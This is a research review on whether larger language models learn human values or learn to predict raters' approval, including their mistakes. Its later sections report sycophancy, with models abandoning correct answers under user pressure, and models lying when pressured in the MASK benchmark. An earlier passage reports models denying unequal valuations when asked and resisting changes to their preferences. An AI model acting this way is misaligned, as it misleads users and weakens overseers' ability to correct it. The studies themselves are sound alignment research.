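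Larger models don't seem to separate moral concerns more clearly than smaller ones. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions. They found a direction for each of five moral concerns and tested it on Reddit posts that people had labelled. Every direction separated the posts to some extent in every base model, but the separation was clearest in Qwen2.5 7B, one of the smallest. Post-training strengthened the directions in some model families and weakened them in others.

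Yu and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect what the models do. Adding a direction to a model's activations shifted its answers to a moral questionnaire towards the corresponding moral concern, and the shift grew steadily with the amount added in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern.

Larger models keep getting closer to human judgments, even if small models represent moral concerns about as clearly as large ones. Both can be true because the probes test an easy task. Recognising that a sentence is about harm is much easier than deciding which of two harms is worse.

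Reblitz-Richardson's results on dilemmas fit this explanation. In one dilemma, a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain, so care conflicts with authority. Probes could pick out such dilemmas, but the directions for the two concerns accounted for only about 12 per cent of the direction for the dilemma, even at the best layer. Most of what distinguishes a dilemma is therefore something other than the two concerns, and may include the conflict between them.

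Representations may also keep improving after accuracy levels off. The 7-billion-parameter model withstood about twice as much random noise in its activations as the 1-billion-parameter model before the probes began to fail. However, the larger model may just have larger activations, which the same noise disturbs less. When Reblitz-Richardson compared two architectures and scaled the noise to the size of the activations, a similar gap shrank from 2.3-fold to 1.2-fold.

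### Ranking one outcome above another

Measurements of how models rank outcomes show much clearer growth. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a coffee mug or receiving $5,000. They put each question 20 times, half with the options in reverse order. They then looked for a set of utilities, numbers that say how much a model values each outcome, that would reproduce its choices:

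P(x over y) = Φ[(μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)]

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If a model's preferences are coherent, utilities fitted to some of its choices should predict the rest.

Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predicted the rest more accurately for more capable models. GPT-4o's utilities predicted 92 per cent of its remaining choices, while the same method applied to random answers predicted 50 per cent. The most capable models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. Mazeika and colleagues plotted most of these results against scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so the trends relate directly to capability and only indirectly to size.

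Their linear probes are more useful for comparing models by size. They trained the probes to predict a model's utilities from its activations, using Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Accuracy was near chance in small models, but in the largest it approached that of utilities fitted directly to the model's choices. Moral topics were already easy to read in a model with 1 billion parameters. The studies used different models and questions, but their results suggest that even small models represent what a moral question is about, while their ranking of the possible outcomes becomes much easier to read as models grow.

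Coherent preferences can still be bad. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities grew more alike as the models became more capable, but that some models had disturbing values, such as valuing the lives of people in different countries unequally, although they denied this when asked. Larger models were also less willing to accept changes to their own preferences. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) finds that newer and larger models choose more decisively in moral dilemmas, and suggests that preference training is the likely cause in commercial models. These changes could all occur without a model having a better idea of what is good, and a model's own preferences may not follow its concept of value.

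### Could the models be predicting people?

Apart from the work on utilities, these benchmarks all count human answers as correct. A model could reach a distance of zero on the Moral Machine by predicting the average participant perfectly, without any separate view about whom the car should spare. SimBench, a benchmark of how well models predict people, includes Moral Machine questions. The 21 per cent gain could therefore reflect better prediction of raters or better representation of human values.

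Moral benchmarks often exclude the cases that would help show whether a model represents human values or predicts raters. ETHICS had several people judge each scenario and dropped the ambiguous ones. This makes the answers more reliable, but it leaves mostly cases on which people agree and are probably right, where the value concept and the rater-prediction concept give the same verdict. The Norm Bank is openly presented as a record of what participants thought. Internal Coherence Maximization doesn't reliably separate the two concepts either, because popular opinion can be as consistent and predictable as the truth. Steering is also inconclusive. If adding "care" to a model's activations changes its questionnaire answers, the model might value care more, or it might be predicting the answers of someone who does.

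*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes someone who witnesses a crime by a person they may know, and asks separately whether it is right to report it, whether people report it, and whether the model itself would. The study gave six models 1,296 prompts that varied the seriousness of the crime and the closeness of the relationship. On average, the models answered that reporting was right in more than 90 per cent of prompts and that they would report the crime themselves about as often, but that people report it in only about half. When the burglar was the witness's best friend, for example, o3-mini answered that reporting was right but that people don't do it, because of loyalty.

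These models clearly distinguish what is right from what people do. But raters reward what they approve of, which may differ from both. A rater who would never report a best friend might still prefer an answer that recommends it. The study therefore separates moral judgment from predicted conduct, but it doesn't establish whether the models' moral judgments are predictions of what people would call right. The same question remains open in Alizadeh and colleagues' work, where models made fewer biased errors on statements that a group "should have" a right than on statements that it has one.

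The whistleblowing study also compares four OLMo models, with two kinds of post-training at each of two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. In all four, the model's own decisions were closer to its moral verdicts than to its predictions about people. One model predicted in 11 per cent of the prompts that people would report the crime, and another did so in 78 per cent. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* attributes such differences to post-training and size together. Two sizes are too few to reveal a trend.

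A more direct test would change what a model believes about people and see whether its moral verdicts also change. *to what extent is qwen3 32b predicting its persona* applies similar reasoning to a model's assistant character. It introduced Qwen3 32B to the claim that this character holds a certain false belief, then checked whether the model adopted that belief in its own answers. When the claim came from further training on documents, the model adopted harmless beliefs to a moderate extent and beliefs that would harm the user to a much smaller extent. The model adopted none of the beliefs when the claim appeared only in the prompt.

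For ratings, researchers could train a model on documents in which raters have started to prefer summaries that leave out one-off gains, then ask it separately which of two summaries is better and which one raters would choose. If the model's concept of value is independent of rater approval, only the second answer should change. If both change, its idea of a better summary is at least partly a prediction of what raters would approve. The persona experiment used a single model, so even this related method has not yet produced a comparison across model sizes.

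Probes could test the same thing using a model's activations. Researchers would collect cases where raters chose the worse answer, such as the two drafts about the warehouse, and train one probe to find the better answer and another to find the one raters chose. Repeating this with models of several sizes would show which answer becomes easier to detect as models grow, and adding each probe's direction to the activations would show which one the models use. The moral probing studies can't be reanalysed this way because they labelled sentences by moral topic and didn't record where people's approval was mistaken. Experiments such as the Deep Value Benchmark test which of two concepts a model learns when both fit its training examples.

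## How well models of different sizes predict people's reactions and mistakes

To predict raters, a model has to account for both what people usually approve of and the mistakes they make. The rater-prediction concept differs from the value concept only in including those mistakes. Researchers have tested how well models predict people's usual reactions much more often than how well they predict people's mistakes. They have also mostly studied survey participants, experimental subjects and students, who may differ from the raters whose judgments are used to train language models.

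### Opinions, dilemmas and experiments

The broadest test is *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), which combines 20 datasets of human answers to opinion polls, personality questionnaires, gambles and moral dilemmas, among other things. Hu and colleagues tested 45 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. Each model had to predict what share of a group would choose each option, and its score on a question was

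S = 100 × [1 − d(P, Q) / d(P, U)]

where P is how people actually divided, Q is the model's prediction and U is an even split between the options. The distance d is half the sum of the differences between two sets of shares. Suppose 70 per cent of people would divert a runaway train and 30 per cent would do nothing. An even split is 0.2 away from this and a prediction of 60 to 40 is 0.1 away, so the prediction scores 50. A prediction of 95 to 5 gets the majority right but scores −25, because it is further off than an even split. (The benchmark actually divides by the average of d(P, U) across a dataset, since some questions divide people evenly and would make the denominator zero.)

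The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, and ten models scored below zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, so current models may do better. The score is also a stricter test than training on ratings requires, because to predict which of two summaries a typical rater will pick, a model only has to identify the one most raters prefer.

Each tenfold increase in parameters raised scores by roughly the same number of points, though the fit is loose. The instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 scored −12 at 3 billion parameters, 24 at 32 billion and 28 at 72 billion. Had scores kept rising at the same rate per tenfold increase after 32 billion, the largest model would have scored about 36. Part of the rise from 3 billion to 32 billion may come from larger models being able to follow the instructions at all.

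Letting models reason for longer made almost no difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.80 to 39.46 with extended reasoning, and that of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.77 to 28.99 with more effort. Hu and colleagues suspect that careful deliberation poorly imitates people who answer by rule of thumb. Takemoto found that reasoning brought small models' moral judgments closer to people's but helped very large models less, so the two results don't clearly conflict.

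Across eight models, SimBench scores had a correlation of 0.939 with MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, but only 0.48 with a test of advanced mathematics. Eight models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but the high correlation with MMLU-Pro suggests that broad knowledge helps a model predict people. It presumably also helps a model judge what is good. A general gain in capability would then improve both abilities, with no obvious advantage for either.

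SimBench compares finished models, which differ in their training data and methods as well as in size. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) avoided these differences by using 85 models with the same architecture and the same source of training text. The models had 0.2 to 12 billion parameters, and their training took between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup> arithmetic operations. The researchers measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the answers people gave. Loss fell steadily as training computation increased. This trend accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in loss on psychology experiments and 85 per cent on the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll.

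The researchers then used 35 larger base models to estimate how accurate a model with a given loss would be. In one learning experiment, the best model predicted 72 per cent of people's choices, and they estimate that reaching 90 per cent would take about 40 times more computation. These results support SimBench's finding that prediction improves with size, and show that the improvement begins before post-training.

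Ziems and colleagues expect that scale alone won't improve predictions on at least a third of the experimental tasks. Some of these tasks depend on human quirks, such as risk aversion or the habit of applying what was learned in one task to a related one. To test whether the models only lacked examples, the researchers trained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on people's responses. On four of the five tasks that had scaled worst, the largest model still had no significant advantage over the smallest. Larger models did do better on two other tasks after the same training, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the difference. Models with more than 8 billion parameters might behave differently.

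The link between general capability and prediction accuracy also depends on the population. Capability explained 60 per cent of the variation in how well models predicted Canadians' opinions, but only 6 per cent for Pakistanis, who appear much less in web text. Scale may therefore help less with predicting raters from groups that the training text barely covers.

### How post-training changes the picture

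Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions on SimBench. Instruction tuning raised scores by as much as 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The gain shrank as disagreement grew, and the base models did better on the most divisive questions. Instruction-tuned models follow the task better but tend to put too much weight on a single answer. The researchers estimate that the first effect adds 6.46 points on average and the second takes away 1.74.

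In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected a much larger dataset of human behaviour, made up of transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. They measured the probability that each model gave to what a participant did next. Post-trained models almost always predicted participants' behaviour less well than the base models they came from. This held across model sizes and for training in following instructions, reasoning and handling images. The average loss was small, about 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for reasoning.

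After post-training, newer Qwen models lose more of their ability to predict people, or at least show less of it. The loss grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people. The effect was largest in experiments on reasoning and language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's biases from text and that training for correct answers overwrites them.

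The two studies probably disagree partly because they obtained predictions from the models differently. SimBench read base models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters but had instruction-tuned models write out percentages, which works better for them. Binz and colleagues had both kinds of model continue a transcript, a task that suits base models. A post-trained model that continues a transcript may answer as a careful assistant would while still representing what an ordinary participant would do.

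One of their results makes it less likely that the knowledge is permanently lost. Centaur is a Llama model that researchers trained further on human responses from psychology experiments. It predicted people's responses on tasks it had not seen better than the original model did, by 0.28 standard deviations. Further training can therefore make a model more human-like if it rewards human answers, or less human-like if it rewards correct ones. Training on ratings rewards some of each, because raters favor correct answers except where they are wrong themselves.

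### Predicting ratings and expert preferences

Reward models offer a more direct measurement because developers can test them on preferences that weren't in their training data. *WorldPM* (2025) found that reward models improved with scale on judgments that have an objective answer, but found no such trend in subjective domains. It suggests style as a likely cause, because the reward models relied less on style with more training, while the human judgments in the subjective tests still reflected it.

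If that explanation is right, the reward models may have kept learning even though the trend is flat. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally accurate summaries 80 per cent of the time. A reward model that ignores length will match them on half of these pairs, while one that always picks the longer summary will match them on 80 per cent. Learning to ignore length would make the reward model worse at predicting the raters but better at judging summaries. If that happened, it would be some evidence that larger-scale training on preferences can favour the value concept.

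Another possibility is that people's tastes in style differ, and the reward model may have learned what one crowd likes while the test measures what a smaller group likes. In that case, the reward model has moved closer to a different set of raters, not to human values. The result also doesn't apply to blind spots that nearly all raters share, such as a footnote that hardly anyone opens.

Expert judgments are harder still to predict. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose one proposal from each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. They kept only pairs where the researchers felt confident after a discussion and gave the two proposals clearly different scores. They estimated that another researcher would agree with these researchers' choices 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable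 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and most models were close to chance. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score 60 per cent or more about one time in 25, so even the best score could be partly luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objects that the researchers and the models both made too little effort. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent around ten minutes on each proposal, and the models wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. More effort might improve the models' choices, but disagreement among the researchers limits how predictable they are. Before the discussions and the selection of confident answers, they agreed only an estimated 53 per cent of the time. Some of that disagreement came from misreading a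 proposal, and a model can't learn to predict a one-off misreading.

The test also doesn't show whether a model fails because it doesn't know which proposal is more promising or because it doesn't know what researchers like. In either case, strong general ability has not been enough to predict these experts.

### Which questions people find hard

A model that can predict which questions people get wrong has at least some information about the gaps in their knowledge. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to estimate the difficulty of questions from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test and two parts of the SAT, an American college admissions test. Each model saw the correct answers, so it only had to judge how hard students would find the questions. Li and colleagues compared these estimates with real students' results, using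 a rank correlation that is 1 when the two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated.

They conclude that size does not reliably help. GPT-5 averaged 0.34, below the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44. But the smaller and larger models within each family tell a different story:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.04 (7 billion) | 0.10 (13 billion) |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.24 (7 billion) | 0.35 (32 billion) |
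| Qwen3 | 0.26 (8 billion) | 0.31 (32 billion) |
| GPT-4o | 0.31 (mini) | 0.40 (full) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 (mini) | 0.44 (full) |

The larger model did better in all five families, so the claim that size doesn't help holds mainly for comparisons between families and at the top of the range. GPT-5, whose size is undisclosed, differs from GPT-4.1 in training and possibly also in size.

The strongest models tended to underestimate how much students struggle. One reason may be that models now find many of the questions that students get wrong easy. On the medical exam, more than 90 per cent of the models could solve 70 per cent of the questions that students found hardest. A model's own errors are therefore poor predictors of people's errors. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, found the same in a word puzzle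 with results from 10,000 solvers. The words that models missed correlated only weakly (0.28 to 0.42) with the words people missed, and models nearly always missed "data" and "acai", which most people found.

Results from inside the models look much better. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes to predict the difficulty of problems from the activations of 60 models. For problems from a mathematics competition, with difficulty based on how people had done, the best probe reached a rank correlation of 0.88. For programming contests it reached 0.81. The accuracy of the probes also rose with size, following

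1 − ρ = C × N<sup>−α</sup>

where ρ is the probe's rank correlation with the difficulty ratings, N is the number of parameters and C is a constant. The exponent α was 0.045 for mathematics and 0.066 for programming. A tenfold larger model therefore closes about 10 per cent of the remaining gap to a perfect correlation in mathematics, and about 14 per cent in programming. For a third set of problems, with difficulty based on how other language models had done, the exponent was only 0.020.

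The trend is noisy, since size accounts for just 40 per cent of the variation in mathematics. The exponents aren't comparable with the 0.10 Takemoto found for moral dilemmas, because the two studies measured gaps in different units.

Larger models can hold better information about difficulty and still not give reliably better estimates of it. A probe learns from examples. Lugoloobi and Russell trained theirs on 500 problems with known difficulty ratings to find the combination of activations that matched those ratings. A model that is simply asked about difficulty has to find that combination without help. It may instead report how hard the problem seems to be for the model itself, or what people tend to say about such problems. The probe might also rely on clues that go along with difficulty, such as advanced terminology, which a model wouldn't necessarily use in its answer. The two studies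 also used different questions, which may explain part of the contrast.

Probing is a better comparison than prompting for training on ratings, because training can use thousands of examples of people's judgments to find information that doesn't appear in the model's answers. The size trend in the probes is therefore modest evidence that rater prediction becomes more salient with scale. But the probes predict only how many people fail on a problem, and a model could detect that a summary is hard to check without being able to predict which way the rater will misjudge it.

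### Reproducing particular mistakes

Predicting a specific mistake requires knowing how someone arrives at it. In *Learning to Make Mistakes*, Ross and Andreas (2025) give the example of a pupil who has to find the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10. The right answer is 27, the largest number minus the smallest, but a pupil who thinks the range is just the largest number will answer 17. They report that language models are much worse at simulating errors like this than at solving the problems.

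One training method needs no records of real pupils. A model makes up a wrong answer, works out what misunderstanding could have led to it, and then answers the question again as a pupil with that misunderstanding. If it gives the same wrong answer, the misunderstanding probably explains the error, so the example gets more weight in training. This training made models up to 9 per cent more accurate at giving the wrong answer that goes with a described misunderstanding. It also made them 15 per cent better at identifying the misunderstanding from a wrong answer. The gains suggest that the models already contained some of what they needed to reproduce human errors but did not use it when asked.

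Real records of people's behaviour help more. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 100,000 examples from 100 chess players, then adapted copies of it to 30 individual players using 1,000 examples each. These copies predicted the player's move 51 per cent of the time. Maia2, a chess program that learned from human games, reached 45 per cent, and GPT-5.4, given only a prompt asking it to imitate the player, reached 23 per cent. In this test, data about how people play helped more than general capability. StudentSim also did better than GPT-5.4 in mathematics and in English writing by second-language learners.

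A developer that collects ratings is building a similar dataset about its raters. The pooled stage resembles ordinary reward-model training, which could teach a model the errors most raters share, even without data on who gave which rating. Yang and colleagues did not compare model sizes, so their results can't show whether a larger model would learn those errors from fewer examples.

Prompt wording also affects how well a model predicts mistakes. A capable model told to play a weak student has to answer below its ability, and Li and colleagues found that such instructions usually changed its test scores by less than one percentage point. In *HACHIMI-II*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) instead had a model predict in the third person what a particular student would do, based on that student's earlier answers. The model could then use the right solution to work out where the student would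 go wrong. In one problem, a pupil walks 300 metres at 10 metres a minute and returns at 15. The correct average speed is 12, which all three role-play simulations gave, but the third-person prediction was that this pupil would average the two speeds and answer 12.5. The pupil did get the question wrong, although the record doesn't include the pupil's answer.

Without any further training, the method matched whether real students were right or wrong in 75, 61 and 63 per cent of cases on three datasets. The best role-play results were 53, 52 and 48 per cent. Students in the first dataset got 83 per cent of the questions right, so always predicting a correct answer would have matched more outcomes than the method did, though it would never have predicted a mistake. A simulation that made the right number of mistakes but placed them at random would have matched about 72 per cent, only three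 points below the method. On the dataset with 63 per cent agreement, random placement would have matched about 53 per cent, so there the method clearly had some ability to predict which questions students would get wrong. It was much better at estimating each student's ability than at predicting individual mistakes.

All of these studies concern people solving problems, while a rater judges solutions written by someone else. The tasks overlap, since a rater who doesn't understand one-off gains is likely to misjudge a summary that mentions one. But raters also make mistakes that students don't, such as being persuaded by confident wording, and exam data doesn't include those mistakes.

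### Flaws that raters miss

In the company summary example, a model can identify the misleading draft from the footnote about the warehouse. To predict the rating, it must also infer that a rater with ten minutes won't get to page 47.

Researchers have trained models as critics to study how well they find flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries. The critiques helped people notice flaws they would have missed, including some in deliberately misleading summaries. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI ran a critic over ChatGPT training data and found hundreds of errors in answers that raters had marked as flawless. Models can therefore find flaws that raters overlook, and at least on summaries this ability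 improves with size. However, the critics reported some problems that didn't exist.

Neither study asked the models to predict which flaws a rater would overlook. A critic could find an error in an answer marked as flawless without any information about the rater's approval, and if asked, might well have predicted that the rater would catch the error. The work on students comes closest to testing this kind of prediction, but it concerns errors in people's own answers and doesn't compare models by size. The evidence that models can find flaws is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they can predict which ones raters will miss.

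A model that can find the flaws in summaries can't always predict which ones raters will miss. Suppose raters look at 100 flawed summaries and miss the flaw in 30 of them. A model that finds all 100 flaws and predicts that raters will too is right about the raters in 70 cases. If it instead predicts 30 misses but picks them at random, it will be right in about 58 cases on average. To get more than 70 right, its predictions have to reflect what makes a flaw easy to overlook, for instance that it sits in a footnote or that the summary agrees with the main table.

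If a model predicts that raters will catch every flaw, it will score answers the same way whether it is predicting raters or applying human values. Training on ratings can't favour either approach while the scores match, but the model can learn from the ratings which flaws raters miss. Researchers could test whether larger models learn this from fewer examples. They would give models of several sizes the same flawed summaries with a growing number of real ratings, then test how well each model predicts which flaws raters will miss in new summaries.

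## How finished models of different sizes behave when approval and truth conflict

A model may know the right answer while the user would clearly prefer a different one. Several research groups have set up this conflict, usually by adding a false claim to a question the model can answer, and compared how models of different sizes respond. Early results suggested that larger models give in more. Later work found that this depends on whether the models have been post-trained and on how the user applies pressure.

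### Early signs that larger models agree more

Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, asked models for opinions on politics, philosophy and language research. Each question came with a short biography that revealed the user's view. For example, a researcher who thought recent progress in her field had been remarkable asked whether most recent work in it was on the wrong track. Larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, picked the user's preferred answer more often. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites this result as early evidence that sycophancy can worsen with scale. The trend already appeared in base models, and training on ratings did little to change it, so raters were probably not its main source.

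Perez and colleagues suggested that base models had picked up the habit of agreeing from internet discussions, where people often talk to others who share their views. One reply was that this is ordinary text prediction. Text with a particular slant usually continues with the same slant, so a model that agrees is continuing the document plausibly and needn't represent anyone's approval. Larger models would then agree more because they detect the slant more reliably. High agreement rates also don't show that the models were confident, because the test counted how often the agreeing answer was the likelier one. A model that gave that answer a probability of 55 per cent every time would score 100 per cent.

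The other reply was that the trend doesn't hold for all base models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) describes a rerun of the language-research questions in which OpenAI's base models were not sycophantic, or only very slightly so. The largest GPT-3 base model sided with the user about half the time, while two later instruction-tuned models did so more than 90 per cent of the time. Matching the original prompt and counting method hardly changed the result. The two companies' base models probably differed in some other way, perhaps in their training text.

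*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports the same trend in Google's PaLM models. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 per cent between 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0 per cent at 540 billion. Instruction tuning increased it further. Wei and colleagues saw no clear reason for the effect of size, but noted that larger models may be better at working out which option matches the user's opinion. A small model that can't identify that option will appear to answer independently of the user's opinion.

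They also tested claims such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When no user opinion was given, all but the smallest instruction-tuned model rejected these claims almost every time, but they tended to accept them when a user introduced as a mathematics professor agreed with the claim. About 1,000 steps of extra training, on examples in which a claim's truth didn't depend on the user's opinion, nearly eliminated these errors in the larger models. After the same training, the smallest model started agreeing with every false sum. The larger models therefore already represented which sums were true, and a little training was enough to make them answer accordingly.

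### Truth margin and sensitivity to pressure

A model can keep its answer under pressure for two reasons. It may have favoured the truth so strongly that even a large push wasn't enough, or the push may have been small. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, separated the two by measuring both in the same unit. Each of their questions offers one true and one false answer, and a model's preference between them is

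S = ln P(true) − ln P(false)

The unit is the logit. At zero the model is undecided, and each extra logit multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by about 2.7. The truth margin, S<sub>0</sub>, is the preference without any pressure. Manipulation sensitivity is how far the preference moves when the prompt endorses the false answer:

ΔS = S<sub>pressure</sub> − S<sub>0</sub>

The answer flips when the push towards the false answer, −ΔS, is larger than S<sub>0</sub>.

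In an invented example, a user asks whether the longest river in France is the Loire or the Seine and adds, "I'm quite sure it's the Seine." Without that claim, a small model gives the Loire 88 per cent, a margin of 2 logits. The claim moves the margin down 3 logits to −1, or 27 per cent, and the model answers wrongly. A larger model starts at 99.3 per cent, a margin of 5. The claim moves it further, by 3.5 logits, but it ends at 1.5, or 82 per cent, and still answers correctly. The larger model's final margin is 2.5 logits higher than the small model's because it started 3 logits higher and its greater sensitivity to the claim took away only 0.5 of that lead.

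De Marez and colleagues compared 56 open models from six families, with 0.3 billion to 32 billion parameters. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly without pressure, then added one of 13 kinds of social context. Five kinds, such as the user mentioning that they were a professor, endorsed no answer and changed fewer than 1 per cent of answers. The other eight endorsed the false answer. An expert's endorsement changed 55 per cent of answers, a very confident user's 47 per cent, and a very unsure user's 17 per cent.

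The table shows the typical change from the smallest to the largest model in a family. Positive numbers favour the truth.

| Change with size | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Truth margin | +2.88 logits | +7.68 logits |
| Manipulation sensitivity | −0.85 logits | +1.44 logits |
| Preference for the truth under pressure | +2.19 logits | +9.55 logits |
| Cases in which the larger model favoured the truth more under pressure | 81.0% | 94.1% |

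The first two rows don't add up to the third because all three are medians. The sum holds for each question and kind of pressure, but the median of a set of sums needn't equal the sum of the medians. If three questions gain 1, 3 and 8 logits of margin and change by +2, −1 and −3 through sensitivity, the medians are 3 and −1, which add up to 2. The net changes are 3, 2 and 5, and their median is 3.

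On these questions, the preference for the truth grew with scale more than three times as much as the pull of false claims in base models. In instruction-tuned models, that preference grew even more, and the pull weakened. The loss of 0.85 logits in base models doesn't describe individual questions well, though, because the results formed two groups, with size making the models more sensitive on some questions and less sensitive on others.

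The logit scale also makes the two columns hard to compare. Truth margins varied 3.9 times as widely in instruction-tuned models as in their base versions, so the same degree of influence produces a larger number for the instruction-tuned models. When De Marez and colleagues adjusted for this, they found no reliable overall difference in sensitivity between instruction-tuned and base models. Instruction tuning mainly made models favour the right answer more strongly to begin with.

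Larger instruction-tuned models gave in less often than smaller ones, whether they had favoured the truth weakly or strongly at first. Base models showed no clear trend with size, because many of their gains came on answers that weren't close to flipping. Instruction tuning reduced the worst-case flip rate in 17 of 23 pairs of models, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

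Questions with two fixed answers leave out much of what a rater judges. A model that summarises the company's accounts can please a rater without stating anything false by leaving out the warehouse sale. It can also mention the sale only in the last paragraph or praise the headline profit too warmly. De Marez and colleagues also kept only facts that a model already knew, so their results don't cover questions where it has to work out the truth while a user presses for the wrong answer.

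### Giving in before and after post-training

A user can state a false claim when asking a question, or object to the model's answer afterward. Yao and colleagues tested both situations on 13 model versions from successive stages of training in five lineages, all with 7 billion to 8 billion parameters. They found that before post-training, models already learn to defer to a claim in the prompt, but they learn to give in to an objection mostly during post-training.

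Every base model shifted towards claims in the prompt and ranked the sources of those claims much as its post-trained descendants did. Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons, such as whether a professor's claim moved a model more than a claim from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. The result of a comparison stayed the same after post-training in 196 of 200 cases across the lineages and four sets of questions. Merely pointing out that B is one of the options had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying that the answer is B, so part of the shift isn't deference.

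Post-training made the models' lead for their preferred answer two to twenty times larger, but usually improved their accuracy by only a few percentage points. Because of the larger lead, their answers changed less often, even where the claim shifted their preferences as much as before. A model that is more certain of its wrong answers is also harder to correct.

Objections worked differently. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept correct answers. Post-trained models abandoned more than half of the answers they had been unsure of, and between 6 and 52 per cent of those they had been surest of. If the user named a wrong alternative instead, post-trained models switched to it in 61 to 100 per cent of cases, compared with 12 to 52 per cent when the same sentence came before the question. Most of them gave up firm answers almost as readily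 as uncertain ones. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, since a model that treated the objection as evidence should resist more when it was surer, as only Qwen2.5 did. Base models may have kept their answers partly because of a tendency to repeat earlier text, which would preserve an answer whether or not the model had weighed the objection.

This compliance appeared after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, before any training on preferences, so ratings are not its only source. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 series, while in OLMo 2 it kept growing. If the example answers include many polite apologies, a model could learn from those alone to back down.

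The distinction explains part of the disagreement about where sycophancy comes from. Perez, Wei and their colleagues put the user's opinion in the prompt and found that base models agreed with it, while tests of assistants in conversation suggest that sycophancy comes from post-training. The distinction doesn't explain the result for OpenAI's base models, which came from one of the tests that Perez and colleagues used.

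Yao and colleagues also tested how claims in the user's prompt affect larger models, Llama 3.1 at 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 at up to 72 billion. From 7 billion parameters upwards, larger base models were hardly better at resisting the user's claim. De Marez and colleagues found a greater benefit from scale, but their smallest models had only 0.3 billion parameters, so much of the gain may have come from sizes below 7 billion. Scale may also affect how models answer their trivia questions differently from how models answer the academic questions that Yao and colleagues used.

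More encouragingly, the larger Qwen2.5 models gave more weight to expertise. The smallest base model moved 0.5 logits further for a user's claim than for a professor's, but the largest moved 0.5 logits further for the professor's. In the instruction-tuned versions, the gap went from 0.25 logits in the user's favour at the smallest size to 1.8 in the professor's at the largest. If the user's approval were the main influence on a model's answers, the user's claim should move it more. Giving more weight to expertise is consistent with tracking the truth, but also with predicting what most readers find credible.

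### More knowledge without more honesty

A model that adopts a user's false claim may have taken the claim as evidence. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to rule this out with 1,500 cases in which a model has a reason to state something false but receives no new evidence for it. For example, the model might have to write a press statement for an organisation that the facts would embarrass. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model about the fact three times in neutral terms to establish what it believed. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted that belief, and measured accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth.

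Across 27 models, training computation had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 27 per cent of cases, Llama 3.1 405B in 28 per cent, GPT-4o in 45 per cent and Grok 2 in 63 per cent. These models date from early 2025 or before, but the results show that a model can become better informed without becoming more likely to say what it believes.

The way honesty is scored weakens the negative correlation as evidence that scale makes models less honest. The score is the share of all cases in which the model didn't lie, including those in which it had no consistent belief and so couldn't lie. Ignorance therefore raises the score. Suppose a small model has beliefs in 60 per cent of cases and lies in half of those, or 30 per cent of all cases. It scores 70. A larger model that has beliefs in 90 per cent of cases and lies in 45 per cent of those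 scores only about 60, although it lies less often when it has a belief.

MASK also tests obedience as much as approval-seeking, since the pressure to lie often comes from the task itself. Raters usually reward models for following instructions, so a model could learn to write a misleading press statement without learning which falsehoods raters miss.

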